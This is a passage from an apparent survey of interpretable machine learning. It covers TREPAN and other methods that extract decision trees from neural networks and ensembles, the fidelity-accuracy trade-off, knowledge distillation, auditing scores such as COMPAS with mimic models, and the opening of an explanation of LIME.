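Their 1994 algorithm produced if-then rules, and it asked the oracle about whole regions of inputs, such as whether every patient over 60 with chest pain gets the same diagnosis. Thrun's validity interval analysis tries to prove claims of this kind, and they are hard to settle for a network with several layers. Craven also found that as a list of rules grows, it becomes harder to identify the inputs that no rule covers yet. TREPAN, the successor, therefore grows a decision tree, which gives an answer for every input from the start, and it asks the oracle about one input at a time. Any classifier can answer a question like that, so TREPAN also works on ensembles and on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by looking up similar past cases. (The name refers to the old surgical practice of drilling a hole in the skull,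 although TREPAN never looks inside the network.)

### How TREPAN grows a tree

An ordinary tree-growing program such as C4.5 starts with all the training examples, picks the question that best separates the classes, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats the process in each branch with fewer examples each time. If 303 patients divide evenly at every question, only about 19 are left in each branch after four questions, which is little evidence for choosing a fifth. Before choosing each question, TREPAN adds artificial cases, labelled by the network, until the branch has at least 1,000 cases. Craven later raised this minimum to 10,000.

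An artificial case must meet the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the branch. If the branch is for loan applicants over 50 with no savings, every artificial applicant must be over 50 and have no savings. Within those limits, TREPAN picks a value for each feature at random from that feature's own distribution in the training data. For a yes-or-no feature, the distribution is how often each answer occurs. For a numerical feature, TREPAN places a small bell curve over every value in the training data and adds the curves together.

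TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it ignores correlations between them. If the training data contains some 19-year-olds and some people who have spent 25 years in the same job, it will sometimes produce a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The network labels this applicant like any other, and the tree may use some of its few questions to describe how the network treats people who can't exist.

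The version in Craven's thesis partly remedies this by re-estimating the distributions inside a branch from the training examples that reach it. Once the tree has split on whether an applicant is under 25, the artificial applicants in the "yes" branch get job histories typical of young people. TREPAN does this only if the branch's examples differ significantly from those higher up the tree on a statistical test, because an estimate from a handful of examples could be worse than the general one.

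TREPAN also differs from C4.5 in the order in which it expands the tree. It keeps a queue of unfinished nodes and always expands the one with the highest priority:

$$\text{priority}(N)=\text{reach}(N)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(N)\big)$$

Here $\text{reach}(N)$ is the estimated share of all cases that reach node $N$, and $\text{fidelity}(N)$ is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that reach the node and are classified differently by the tree and the network, which is the most that expanding the node could add to the tree's overall fidelity.

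Suppose 40% of cases reach one node, where the fidelity is 0.9, and 10% reach another, where it is 0.5. Their priorities are 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04 and 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, so TREPAN expands the less visited node first. The order matters because the user limits the number of questions, and TREPAN may reach the limit long before the tree matches the network everywhere.

The questions can be N-of-M rules, like the ones Towell and Shavlik extracted. TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding one condition at a time, either keeping N the same or raising it by one, so "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". It keeps a change if the new question separates the answers better. TREPAN doesn't use the same feature in two N-of-M questions on one path, because inventing a case that satisfies both could require solving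 a very hard logic problem.

A node becomes a leaf, with no further questions, when the network almost certainly gives the same answer to everything that reaches it. If all the cases so far have had the same answer, TREPAN keeps drawing more until one gets a different answer or until it has seen

$$m=\frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

cases without an exception. In this formula $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate, and $z$ depends on how confident the user wants to be. For 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of cases are exceptions, $z$ is 1.645 and $m$ comes to 52. This is a much weaker guarantee than Thrun's proofs, and it applies to cases drawn the way TREPAN draws them, which may not resemble real ones. But it is cheap. The time needed to expand a node grows at worst with the square of the number of cases and the cube of the number of features, which is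 far slower than the growth in the number of possible inputs.

### Results on four tasks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They removed one vote from the Congress data to make the task harder. Each tree could contain at most 15 questions. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the cases held back from training, and the last two are average numbers of questions per tree.

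| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 questions | TREPAN questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

(Craven ran C4.5 again for the thesis, with slightly different results, including the 74.6% for heart disease mentioned earlier.)

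TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the advantage over C4.5 was statistically significant on every task except promoters. This is surprising because C4.5 learned from the true answers, while TREPAN learned only from the network's. Copying a network might not beat learning directly from the data on other tasks, since Craven chose tasks on which networks were already more accurate than trees. Where trees do just as well, there is little reason to train a network and then copy it.

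The trees are also harder to read than the number of questions suggests. One tree in the thesis, for protein-coding DNA, has only two questions: whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and whether at least 14 of another 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA word. A reader can work through the tree for one strand of DNA, but there are about 40 million ways to meet exactly 14 of the 28 conditions, so it is hard to picture which strands the tree accepts in general.

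Craven and Shavlik allowed for this by also counting every condition inside every question. By that count, TREPAN's protein-coding trees were still much smaller than C4.5's, averaging 36 conditions against 155, but its promoter trees were about twice as large as C4.5's. Craven assumed that shorter trees are easier to understand, citing psychological research on people's preference for simple concepts, but did not test the trees on readers.

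### Ensembles, exchange rates and lifts

Craven's 1996 thesis extended the tests to six classification tasks, including diagnosing faults on telephone lines. The opaque model for that task was an ensemble of 20 networks with nearly 11,000 parameters in total. TREPAN's trees matched its answers 89.3% of the time and diagnosed 63.3% of faults correctly, compared with 65.3% for the ensemble and 60.7% for C4.5. Craven believed this was the first time anyone had applied a rule-extraction method to something other than a single network.

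In the thesis, Craven also removed parts of TREPAN one at a time to see which mattered. Without artificial cases, fidelity was clearly lower on three of the six tasks, and on two of those it often fell as the tree grew. Artificial cases made little difference for protein coding, which already had thousands of real examples. They lowered fidelity for the telephone lines, from more than 95% with only real cases to 89.3%, because many features of a telephone line depend on one another and the artificial lines ignored those dependencies. Re-estimating the distributions inside each branch should have helped with this, but it had almost no effect on any task. Craven suggested using a model of the data that includes the known dependencies.

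The best-first order also made little difference to fidelity. Its main benefit was that the user could stop growing the tree at any number of questions, whereas adding a whole level at a time roughly doubles the tree's size at each step.

Other researchers had built two of the thesis's networks for their own purposes. One, from a group led by Andreas Weigend, predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the group wanted to understand it. TREPAN produced a tree with five questions that predicted whether the rate would go up or down. The tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of days, and adding questions hardly helped. Most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so a tiny difference could turn "slightly up" into "slightly down". But the tree mostly agreed with the network about the large movements, which account for most of the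 profit and loss. When Craven simulated trading on each set of predictions over the 216 test days, the results therefore followed each other closely.

The other network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. After 60,000 simulated hours of training, it outperformed the best conventional lift-control programs. At each decision it estimated the long-term value of stopping at the next floor and of carrying on, then took the better option.

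Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions as training data, and TREPAN built a tree with four questions from them. The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of new decisions. Although all the training data came from periods when people were only going down, agreement was slightly higher when some were also going up. Nearly all the disagreements occurred when the network rated the two actions about equally.

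In both cases, the fidelity percentage made the tree look worse than it was for most purposes, because it counts a disagreement over a near-tie the same as one over an obvious choice. Craven proposed giving the lift tree a third answer, "either", for near-ties.

Craven acknowledged that he had no strong guarantee about how much work it takes to reach a given fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) returns to this problem with an algorithm called TREPAC. TREPAC also treats the opaque model as an oracle, but it uses "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory to work out how many examples to request and how many questions the tree needs. This theory requires a learner to keep its error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. In a study of gender bias, the paper applies TREPAC to language models based on BERT, which Google released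 in 2018.

### Born again trees

Leo Breiman and Nong Shang approached the same problem from statistics. In 1996 they proposed "born again trees", a method that replaces an ensemble of trees, or another complex predictor, with a single tree that imitates it. Like TREPAN, the method generates new cases, labels them with the complex model, and grows a tree from the results.

The main difference is how it invents the cases. The version in Jiang's *A Comparison of Single Tree Models* (2022) starts by copying a real case at random. Half the time it leaves the copy unchanged, and half the time it replaces one value with the same feature's value from another random case. An artificial loan applicant therefore differs from a real one in at most one value. The method can still produce a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job, but less often than TREPAN, which draws every value separately. Jiang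 generates ten times as many cases as the original dataset contains.

Jiang used the method to imitate BART, a modern ensemble that adds up the predictions of many small trees, and compared the resulting born again trees with trees grown directly from the data. The comparison covered six datasets with numerical answers, such as house prices. The born again trees had significantly lower errors on all six datasets when limited to three levels of questions, and on five of the six with four or five levels. They were usually somewhat larger than the directly grown trees. BART was still far more accurate than any single tree, particularly on the larger datasets. TREPAN's trees had also improved on ordinary trees but lost much of the original model's accuracy.

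*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the structure of the ensemble, rather than invented cases, to construct the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every possible input. The tree's fidelity is therefore 100% and doesn't need to be estimated from a test set. But the smallest exact copy of a complicated ensemble may still be too large to read.

### Zhou's two goals

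The 1995 taxonomy of rule extraction listed both fidelity and accuracy as signs of quality, and researchers tried to maximise both. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that this is often impossible. Zhou and two colleagues had recently published an extraction algorithm with two settings, one giving high fidelity and moderate accuracy and the other the reverse, but they had no principled way to recommend either.

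Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network makes a mistake. Rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it, as the lender's surrogate B did, lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so rules that are more accurate than their network, like some of those described above, could only become perfectly faithful by losing accuracy. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network is right, rules that match it are right too, so a rough first set of rules for a good network can improve on both measures for some time before they conflict.

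Zhou attributes the confusion to researchers pursuing two different goals under one name. Some wanted an accurate model that people could read, and used the network only as a means of getting it. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks, and thinks the result should not be judged on fidelity at all. Others wanted to understand a particular network, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. For this goal, fidelity is essential and the accuracy of the rules is irrelevant. Rules more accurate than the network are even undesirable, because they hide its mistakes.

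TREPAN fits both of Zhou's goals. Craven defines the task as closely approximating the network's predictions, which is the second goal, but the 1995 paper and the thesis also present the trees' accuracy as a success. For someone who just wants a readable model, TREPAN did succeed, because its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four of the original tasks. The promoter trees' fidelity of only 85.7% doesn't matter for that purpose.

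As explanations of the networks, the trees had more mixed results than their fidelity scores suggest. All four tasks have two possible answers, so the published averages are enough to work out what share of the networks' mistakes the trees repeated. The promoter networks were wrong on 9.4% of strands, and the trees disagreed with them on 14.3%. Since the trees were right on 87.6% of strands overall, they must have been right where the networks were wrong on about 5.7% of strands. Both were therefore wrong on about 3.7%, so the trees repeated about 40% of the networks' mistakes. The share was about 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease.

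An auditor who relied on a promoter tree to find its network's weaknesses would therefore miss more than half of them. About 70% of the mistakes the auditor did find would be mistakes that only the tree makes.

TREPAN produced its accurate trees by optimizing for fidelity, which also complicates Zhou's claim that fidelity has "nothing to do with" the goal of getting an accurate, readable model. The claim is reasonable as a rule for judging the finished tree. But when a network is much better at a task than any tree grown directly from the data, imitating the network can be a good way to train a tree, even if nobody needs the imitation to be exact.

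### Agents that affect what they see

Researchers kept mixing the two goals. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) applied Zhou's argument to agents, which are models that take a series of actions, like Craven's lift controller. Bewley found that several recent papers on readable agents optimised one measure but reported another.

Agents make both measures harder to define. There is usually no correct action to compare an agent's choice with, so the nearest equivalent of accuracy is the total reward it collects. Fidelity is ambiguous because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next. If a tree driving a car brakes slightly later than the network it imitates, it reaches the next bend faster than the network ever would, and their actions can then diverge further. A researcher can measure their agreement in the situations the network meets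 or in those the tree meets, and the two scores may be quite different. Two agents can also collect the same reward while behaving very differently, so matching the network's reward doesn't show that a tree works as the network does.

Bewley gives the example of a study by Coppens and colleagues, who trained trees to copy the actions of a network playing a Mario game and then measured the trees' scores. As the trees grew, their scores levelled off at about 30% below the network's, and adding a seventh level, which doubled the tree's size, brought no improvement. In Bewley's earlier work on simulated driving, the largest trees matched the original driver's actions more than 99.9% of the time on test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

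Bewley advises researchers to choose one goal and keep to it. Those who want a readable agent should judge it by its reward, use the opaque agent to guide training, and be willing to discard it afterwards. Those who want to understand the opaque agent should use the readable model to study it, and never expect to put that model in charge. Craven's lift tree suits the second goal. The thesis compares it with the network only in situations that the network had met, which is a sensible test of how well the tree describes the network. The nearly 90% agreement doesn't show how long passengers would wait if the tree ran the lifts.

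## 2006 to 2020: distilling opaque models into trees and additive models

Craven and Shavlik copied networks into trees that people could read. A decade later, engineers began copying large models into small ones to save memory and computing time, and did not expect anyone to read the result. In *Model Compression*, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted the accuracy of a large ensemble on devices such as hearing aids, which have too little computing power to run one. They ran the ensemble on unlabelled cases, including artificial ones made by mixing the values of similar real cases, and trained a single small neural network on its outputs. Such networks were often as accurate as the ensemble and could have a thousandth as many parameters.

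This works like surrogate explanation, but trains a small model instead of a readable one. Researchers interested in explanation soon readopted the technique, along with a discovery about which outputs to copy.

### What a label leaves out

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

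A classifier usually gives every class a probability, but a plain label records only the most likely class and loses the information in the other probabilities. An image classifier may give a photo of a BMW a very low probability of being a garbage truck and a far lower probability of being a carrot. The teacher's probabilities can also reflect that one handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3 and another slightly like a 7, even though both have the label "2".

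The difficulty is that a confident teacher's smaller probabilities may be one in a million or one in a billion, which is too close to zero to affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them. A network calculates a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose an image gets scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and −2 for "7". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.0006%. At a temperature of 4, they are about 79%, 18% and 4%, so the student now has a good reason to learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. If the true labels are available, it helps to train on them as well, with a lower weight.

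Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large network misread 67 of the 10,000 test images, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way misread 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it misread 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After they adjusted one constant to make it more likely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

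Graded outputs also help with a problem Craven met when copying a lift controller into a tree, where nearly all the disagreements between the two were over near-ties. A yes-or-no label doesn't show whether the teacher's confidence was 51% or 99%, so training on labels treats near-ties and obvious choices alike. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out, however, that if the teacher is too accurate and too confident, its probabilities look like plain labels and distillation loses its purpose.

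### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, transferred what a deep network had learned to a readable student model, a soft decision tree. They thought it wise to give up trying to understand the deep network through its individual units.

An ordinary tree is awkward to distil into because it grows one question at a time and never revises the earlier ones. In a soft decision tree, each node $i$ has a set of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, one for each input, and a constant $b_i$. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

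$$p_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i+b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squashing function that a network's units use. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the classes. Because a small change to any weight changes the output only slightly, the developer can choose the size of the tree and then adjust all its nodes together, as in training a network. To classify an image, the tree uses the leaf with the highest probability of being reached. Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but then an explanation would have to include every node.

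On MNIST, a tree eight levels deep was at most 94.45% accurate when trained on the true labels. When trained on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, closing about half the gap to the network's 99.21%. Distillation closed much less of the gap on a dataset of measurements of capital letters. It raised the tree's accuracy from 78% to 81%, while the teacher, an ensemble of networks, was 95.9% accurate.

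Each node assigns a weight to every pixel in the image, so a reader can view its weights as a picture. In a small tree that Frosst and Hinton display, one of the lowest nodes separates 3s from 8s, and its picture highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. To follow one digit through the eight-level tree, a reader has to look at eight of these pictures, each with 784 weights. The whole tree has 255 pictures.

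The tree doesn't explain how the network classifies digits. Frosst and Hinton say it "works in a completely different way", and they propose using it in place of the network wherever explanations are essential. They report its accuracy but not its fidelity, which suits the first of Zhou's two goals, an accurate model that people can read. The accuracy figures imply that the tree and the network agree on between about 96% and 97.6% of the MNIST test images. But the network misclassified only 79 images, and the tree could repeat all of those errors or none of them. On the letters, the tree and its teacher can agree on at most 85.1% of the test images.

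Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, distilled networks into ordinary decision trees. They trained each tree to predict the network's raw scores for all the classes at once, then converted its predictions into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues had shown that matching raw scores is equivalent to distilling at a very high temperature. The distilled trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on labels.

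### Trees for finding a model's faults

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, pursued Zhou's other goal. They built a tree to help data scientists find faults in a complex model that would stay in use, so they judged the tree by its fidelity to that model.

Like TREPAN, their algorithm invents cases for each branch and labels them with the opaque model, but it draws the cases from a mixture of overlapping clusters fitted to the training data, each with its own typical values. One cluster might contain young people with short job histories and another older people with long ones, so the algorithm is much less likely to invent a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job than TREPAN, which draws each value separately. To choose a question for a branch, the algorithm draws only cases that meet every condition on the path to that branch.

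The alternative is to draw cases from the whole mixture and discard those that don't meet the conditions. If only one invented patient in a thousand is over 50 with high cholesterol and swollen legs, this discards almost all of them and leaves the lower branches with very little data. Bastani and colleagues ran the 1996 born again trees method this way, with the same mixture, and their own trees had higher fidelity at every size they tried. Their trees also had higher fidelity on all twelve further problems than trees from CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm that invents no cases. Some of the gains were small. The classification scores combine the share of the model's positive answers that the tree reproduces with the share of the tree's positive answers that match the model's, and a perfect score is 1. Their trees scored 0.957 against CART's 0.945 on a forest for diagnosing breast cancer,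 and 0.900 against 0.818 on one for prostate cancer.

Repeating an extraction with new random cases can produce a different tree, which is worrying if the tree is supposed to describe one fixed model. Bastani and colleagues proved that as the number of random cases grows, their tree approaches the one the algorithm would grow from unlimited data, though that tree may still disagree with the model. To see how quickly the trees converge, they extracted ten from the same diabetes model and counted how often two trees had the same question in the same position. With 20,000 cases for each question, the average was 0.67, so about a third of the questions still depended on chance. The average for born again trees was 0.25.

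Bastani and colleagues then tested whether people could use the trees, which Craven had not done. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and gave them two surrogates for the diabetes model, a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter rule list. The students answered five questions about each, such as which patients a campaign against smoking should target, and were more accurate with the tree. For one question about the rule list, they had to notice that only its first three lines applied to patients taking arthritis medication. On that question, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

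An answer that is correct for a surrogate can still be wrong for the original model, so Bastani and colleagues checked the answers to four of the five questions against the original diabetes model. The tree's answers were right for all four questions, and the rule list's were right for three.

The most useful result was that the tree exposed a fault in the diabetes model. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk and the rest as high risk. A doctor suggested that patients with these diagnoses had at least seen a doctor recently and might have received advice that lowered their risk. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to help might therefore withdraw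 help from patients who were healthier because of that help. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in the model as well as the tree. None of these diagnoses was among the model's 40 most important features overall, so a ranking of features would have missed the pattern.

### Distill-and-Compare

Bastani's method requires running the opaque model on invented cases, which the owner of a commercial model may not allow. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, assume that an auditor has only a table of past cases, listing each person's score from the model and what happened to them afterwards.

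The auditor trains two models on the same table. The mimic model learns to predict the opaque model's score, and the outcome model learns to predict what really happened. Both are generalised additive models, so each has one curve per feature, and the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher for an age group, the opaque model seems to treat that group as riskier than the outcomes justify. Using two models avoids the conflict between fidelity and accuracy, because each model needs only one of them. The subtraction wouldn't work with two decision trees, which may have no splits in common.

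Before comparing the curves, an auditor needs to put the scores and outcomes on the same scale. For example, Chicago's police used a score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, but the actual risk hardly changed for scores below 350 and then rose steeply. In such cases, Tan and colleagues first transformed the scores so that they rose steadily with the risk.

They checked the method on two models whose workings were at least partly public. The first was a simple score for how likely someone stopped by New York police is to have a weapon. It gives 3 points if the officer saw a suspicious object, 1 if the officer saw or heard criminal activity, and 1 if there was a bulge in the person's clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features each, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test, since the score is itself an additive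 model.

The second was the Chicago score. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. Given all 16, the mimic relied on those eight and gave the others, which included race and sex, almost no weight. The outcome model did use the other eight, so they contained information about shootings that the score did not use.

Tan and colleagues then turned to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had obtained COMPAS scores from a Florida county through a public records request. The two models largely agreed about the number of previous offences, and about ages from 20 to 70. They disagreed in several other places:

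- The mimic gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while in the outcome model the youngest defendants had the highest.
- The mimic rated African Americans as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified.
- The mimic also rated women as riskier than the outcomes justified, and men as less risky.

Each difference has several possible explanations. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and only 19% were women, so the curves for these groups are less certain. The outcomes may also reflect past discrimination, which would make them a poor standard for judging the score.

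The mimic was also a poor copy of COMPAS. Its predictions were typically off by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Adding another 3,000 people to the training data barely helped. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from ProPublica's data, and devised a test for this. If, for example, having a job lowers both a defendant's COMPAS score and their chance of reoffending, but the data doesn't include employment, both models will tend to overestimate for people with jobs, and their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to reoffending.

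This weakens the finding about race. If COMPAS uses a feature that is related to race but missing from the mimic's data, the mimic may attribute that feature's effect to race. Cynthia Rudin later used this ambiguity as an argument against surrogates in general. Tan and colleagues included race deliberately, because a model that never sees race can still treat racial groups differently through features such as income. The mimic's curve for race can show such a difference, but it can't show that COMPAS uses race as an input.

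### Trees that can take over the controls

A tree that imitates an agent's network is harder to train, because the tree's mistakes can lead the agent into situations the network never encountered. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama addressed this with VIPER, a method they introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER lets the current tree control the agent, records the situations that arise, and uses the network to determine what it would have done in each. It adds these examples to the training data, trains a new tree, and repeats.

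VIPER also concentrates on the decisions that matter. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the network's estimate of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The chance of using a situation to train the tree is proportional to

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

A situation's chance of appearing in the training data is proportional to the difference in value between its best and worst actions. A situation where those actions are worth 10 and 2 is therefore 80 times as likely to appear as one where they are worth 10 and 9.9. As a result, few of the tree's questions deal with situations where the choice of action matters little.

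The tree was meant to make proofs possible. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of situations in which the action is always the same, so a computer can check the regions one by one, which is much harder with a network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted a tree for a simplified version of the video game Pong and proved that it never loses. They also proved that a tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart is stable, and that a tree for a version of Atari's Pong keeps the same actions under small disturbances to its input. All three trees performed as well as the networks they came from. The proofs apply only to the trees, so a developer who wants to benefit from them has to use the tree instead of the network.

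### Exact copies of forests

A proof about a surrogate would also hold for the original if the surrogate were an exact copy, like the trees that *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* constructs from random forests and similar ensembles. Every question in a forest compares one feature with a threshold. The thresholds together divide the possible inputs into a grid of cells, and the forest's answer is the same everywhere in a cell. With $h_j$ thresholds for feature $j$, the number of cells is

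$$(h_1+1)(h_2+1)\cdots(h_p+1)$$

Two features with three thresholds each give 16 cells, and ten such features give more than a million.

The algorithm finds the shallowest tree that gives the same answer as the forest in every cell. If the forest's answer is the same throughout a region, the region needs no questions. Otherwise, the algorithm considers each way of cutting the region in two, finds the shallowest tree for each part, and keeps the cut for which the deeper of the two trees is shallowest. It stores the result for each region and uses several mathematical shortcuts to skip cuts that can't improve the result.

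The experiments used forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The table shows the average number of leaves in each forest, in the shallowest exact tree, and in that same tree after removing every branch that no training case reaches.

| Data | Forest | Exact tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit applications | 47 | 71 | 16 |
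| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 |

Minimising leaves instead of depth gives smaller trees, but the tree for the breast cancer data still has 890 leaves. Much of an exact tree describes what the forest would do with inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Pruning removes those parts, and the pruned trees average 80.3% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the forests. But a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, and may differ from it on an unusual case missing from the training data.

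### When extraction is feasible

Finding the smallest tree that exactly matches a forest is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard. In practice, the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still produces a tree that matches the forest everywhere, but not necessarily the smallest one. Its trees are about 20% larger.

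Golea proved in 1996 that finding the shortest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained neural network is hard in the worst case, and that finding the best N-of-M rule is hard even for a single unit. These results don't rule out extracting a useful approximation from a particular network, but they mean that a method that is always fast can't always find rules that are both exact and as short as possible.

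Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when copying a model is easier than learning the same function from data. For some functions it is much easier. Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no features, but only five affect its answer. Theorists believe that finding those five from noisy data takes on the order of $100^5$, or ten billion, operations. Someone who can run the network can take two inputs that get different answers and change half of the differing features in one to match the other. Running the network on the result shows which half contains a feature that matters. Repeating this on that half isolates one of the five features in about seven runs.

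Decision trees are harder to distill, because even when a small tree could express exactly what a network has learned, finding that tree by running the network on chosen inputs is NP-hard in general. Boix-Adserà shows that looking inside the network can help, under the assumption that each path through the hidden tree, such as "over 50 and no savings", corresponds to a weighted sum of the activity of the network's internal units. The method searches for conditions that have such a sum and then assembles a tree from them. If every combination of inputs is equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially, so it stays manageable as the problem gets bigger. For other input distributions, it can still double with each extra level of the tree.

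In terms of the 1995 taxonomy, access to the weights can therefore make an infeasible extraction feasible, at least for networks that meet the assumption. Boix-Adserà extracted trees from deep networks, but had trained those networks to learn decision trees. Networks also learn functions that no small tree can express, and no algorithm can produce a small, faithful tree for those functions.

### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

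Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that most surrogates still match their originals only on a finite sample of cases, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey of methods that search for provably best solutions. Exact methods have advanced mainly for ensembles of trees. In 2025, Emine and colleagues published one that removes as many trees as it can and reweights the rest. It looks for an input on which the smaller ensemble gives a different answer from the original, corrects the weights, and repeats until no such input exists. A person reading the smaller ensemble would still have to follow several trees at once.

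Two methods from 2026 relax the guarantee to make the ensemble even smaller. Yajima and Matsui require identical answers only for inputs that resemble the data. Akkerman and colleagues require them only where the original ensemble is also confident. This avoids using most of the model to match answers for unrealistic inputs, such as pregnant men, but somebody has to decide which inputs count as realistic. An auditor looking for strange behaviour in rare cases might decide differently from the developer.

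Other researchers still use an opaque model for some cases. In the hybrid models that Vidal and Ferry describe, a short rule list makes the predictions for the cases it covers, and an opaque model handles the rest. Fidelity isn't a concern for the cases the rules cover, because the rules aren't approximating another model there. The developer can choose how many cases the rules cover, though accuracy usually falls as that number grows.

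The other use of distillation is to get a more accurate readable model, but better methods of training such models directly now offer an alternative. C4.5 and CART choose one question at a time, while newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which this raised accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points. Liu and colleagues gained a similar amount by distilling a network, although on different data. A developer who wants a better small tree may therefore no longer need an opaque model to copy. On complex tasks, however, single trees of any kind are still rarely as accurate as ensembles.

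## 2016 to 2019: explaining one prediction at a time with LIME and SHAP

The trees and additive models of the previous sections suit tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, but text and images don't come in that form. A text classifier may have an input for every word in its vocabulary, and many classifiers first turn words into lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Even for small images of digits, Frosst and Hinton's tree needed 255 pictures. A global surrogate small enough to read must leave out most of what such a model does, and the reader can't tell which of the surrogate's answers to trust.

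Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, instead proposed explaining one prediction at a time, with a method they called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). This is easier because the surrogate is local, meaning that it has to match the model only on inputs similar to the one being explained. It also has to include only what that input contains, so the explanation of a twelve-word review involves at most twelve words, however large the vocabulary. LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

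### How LIME works

Suppose a model rates the review "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME explains the rating in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for a photo they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. The model itself can use quite different features.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. LIME deletes the words or greys out the patches.
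3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original.
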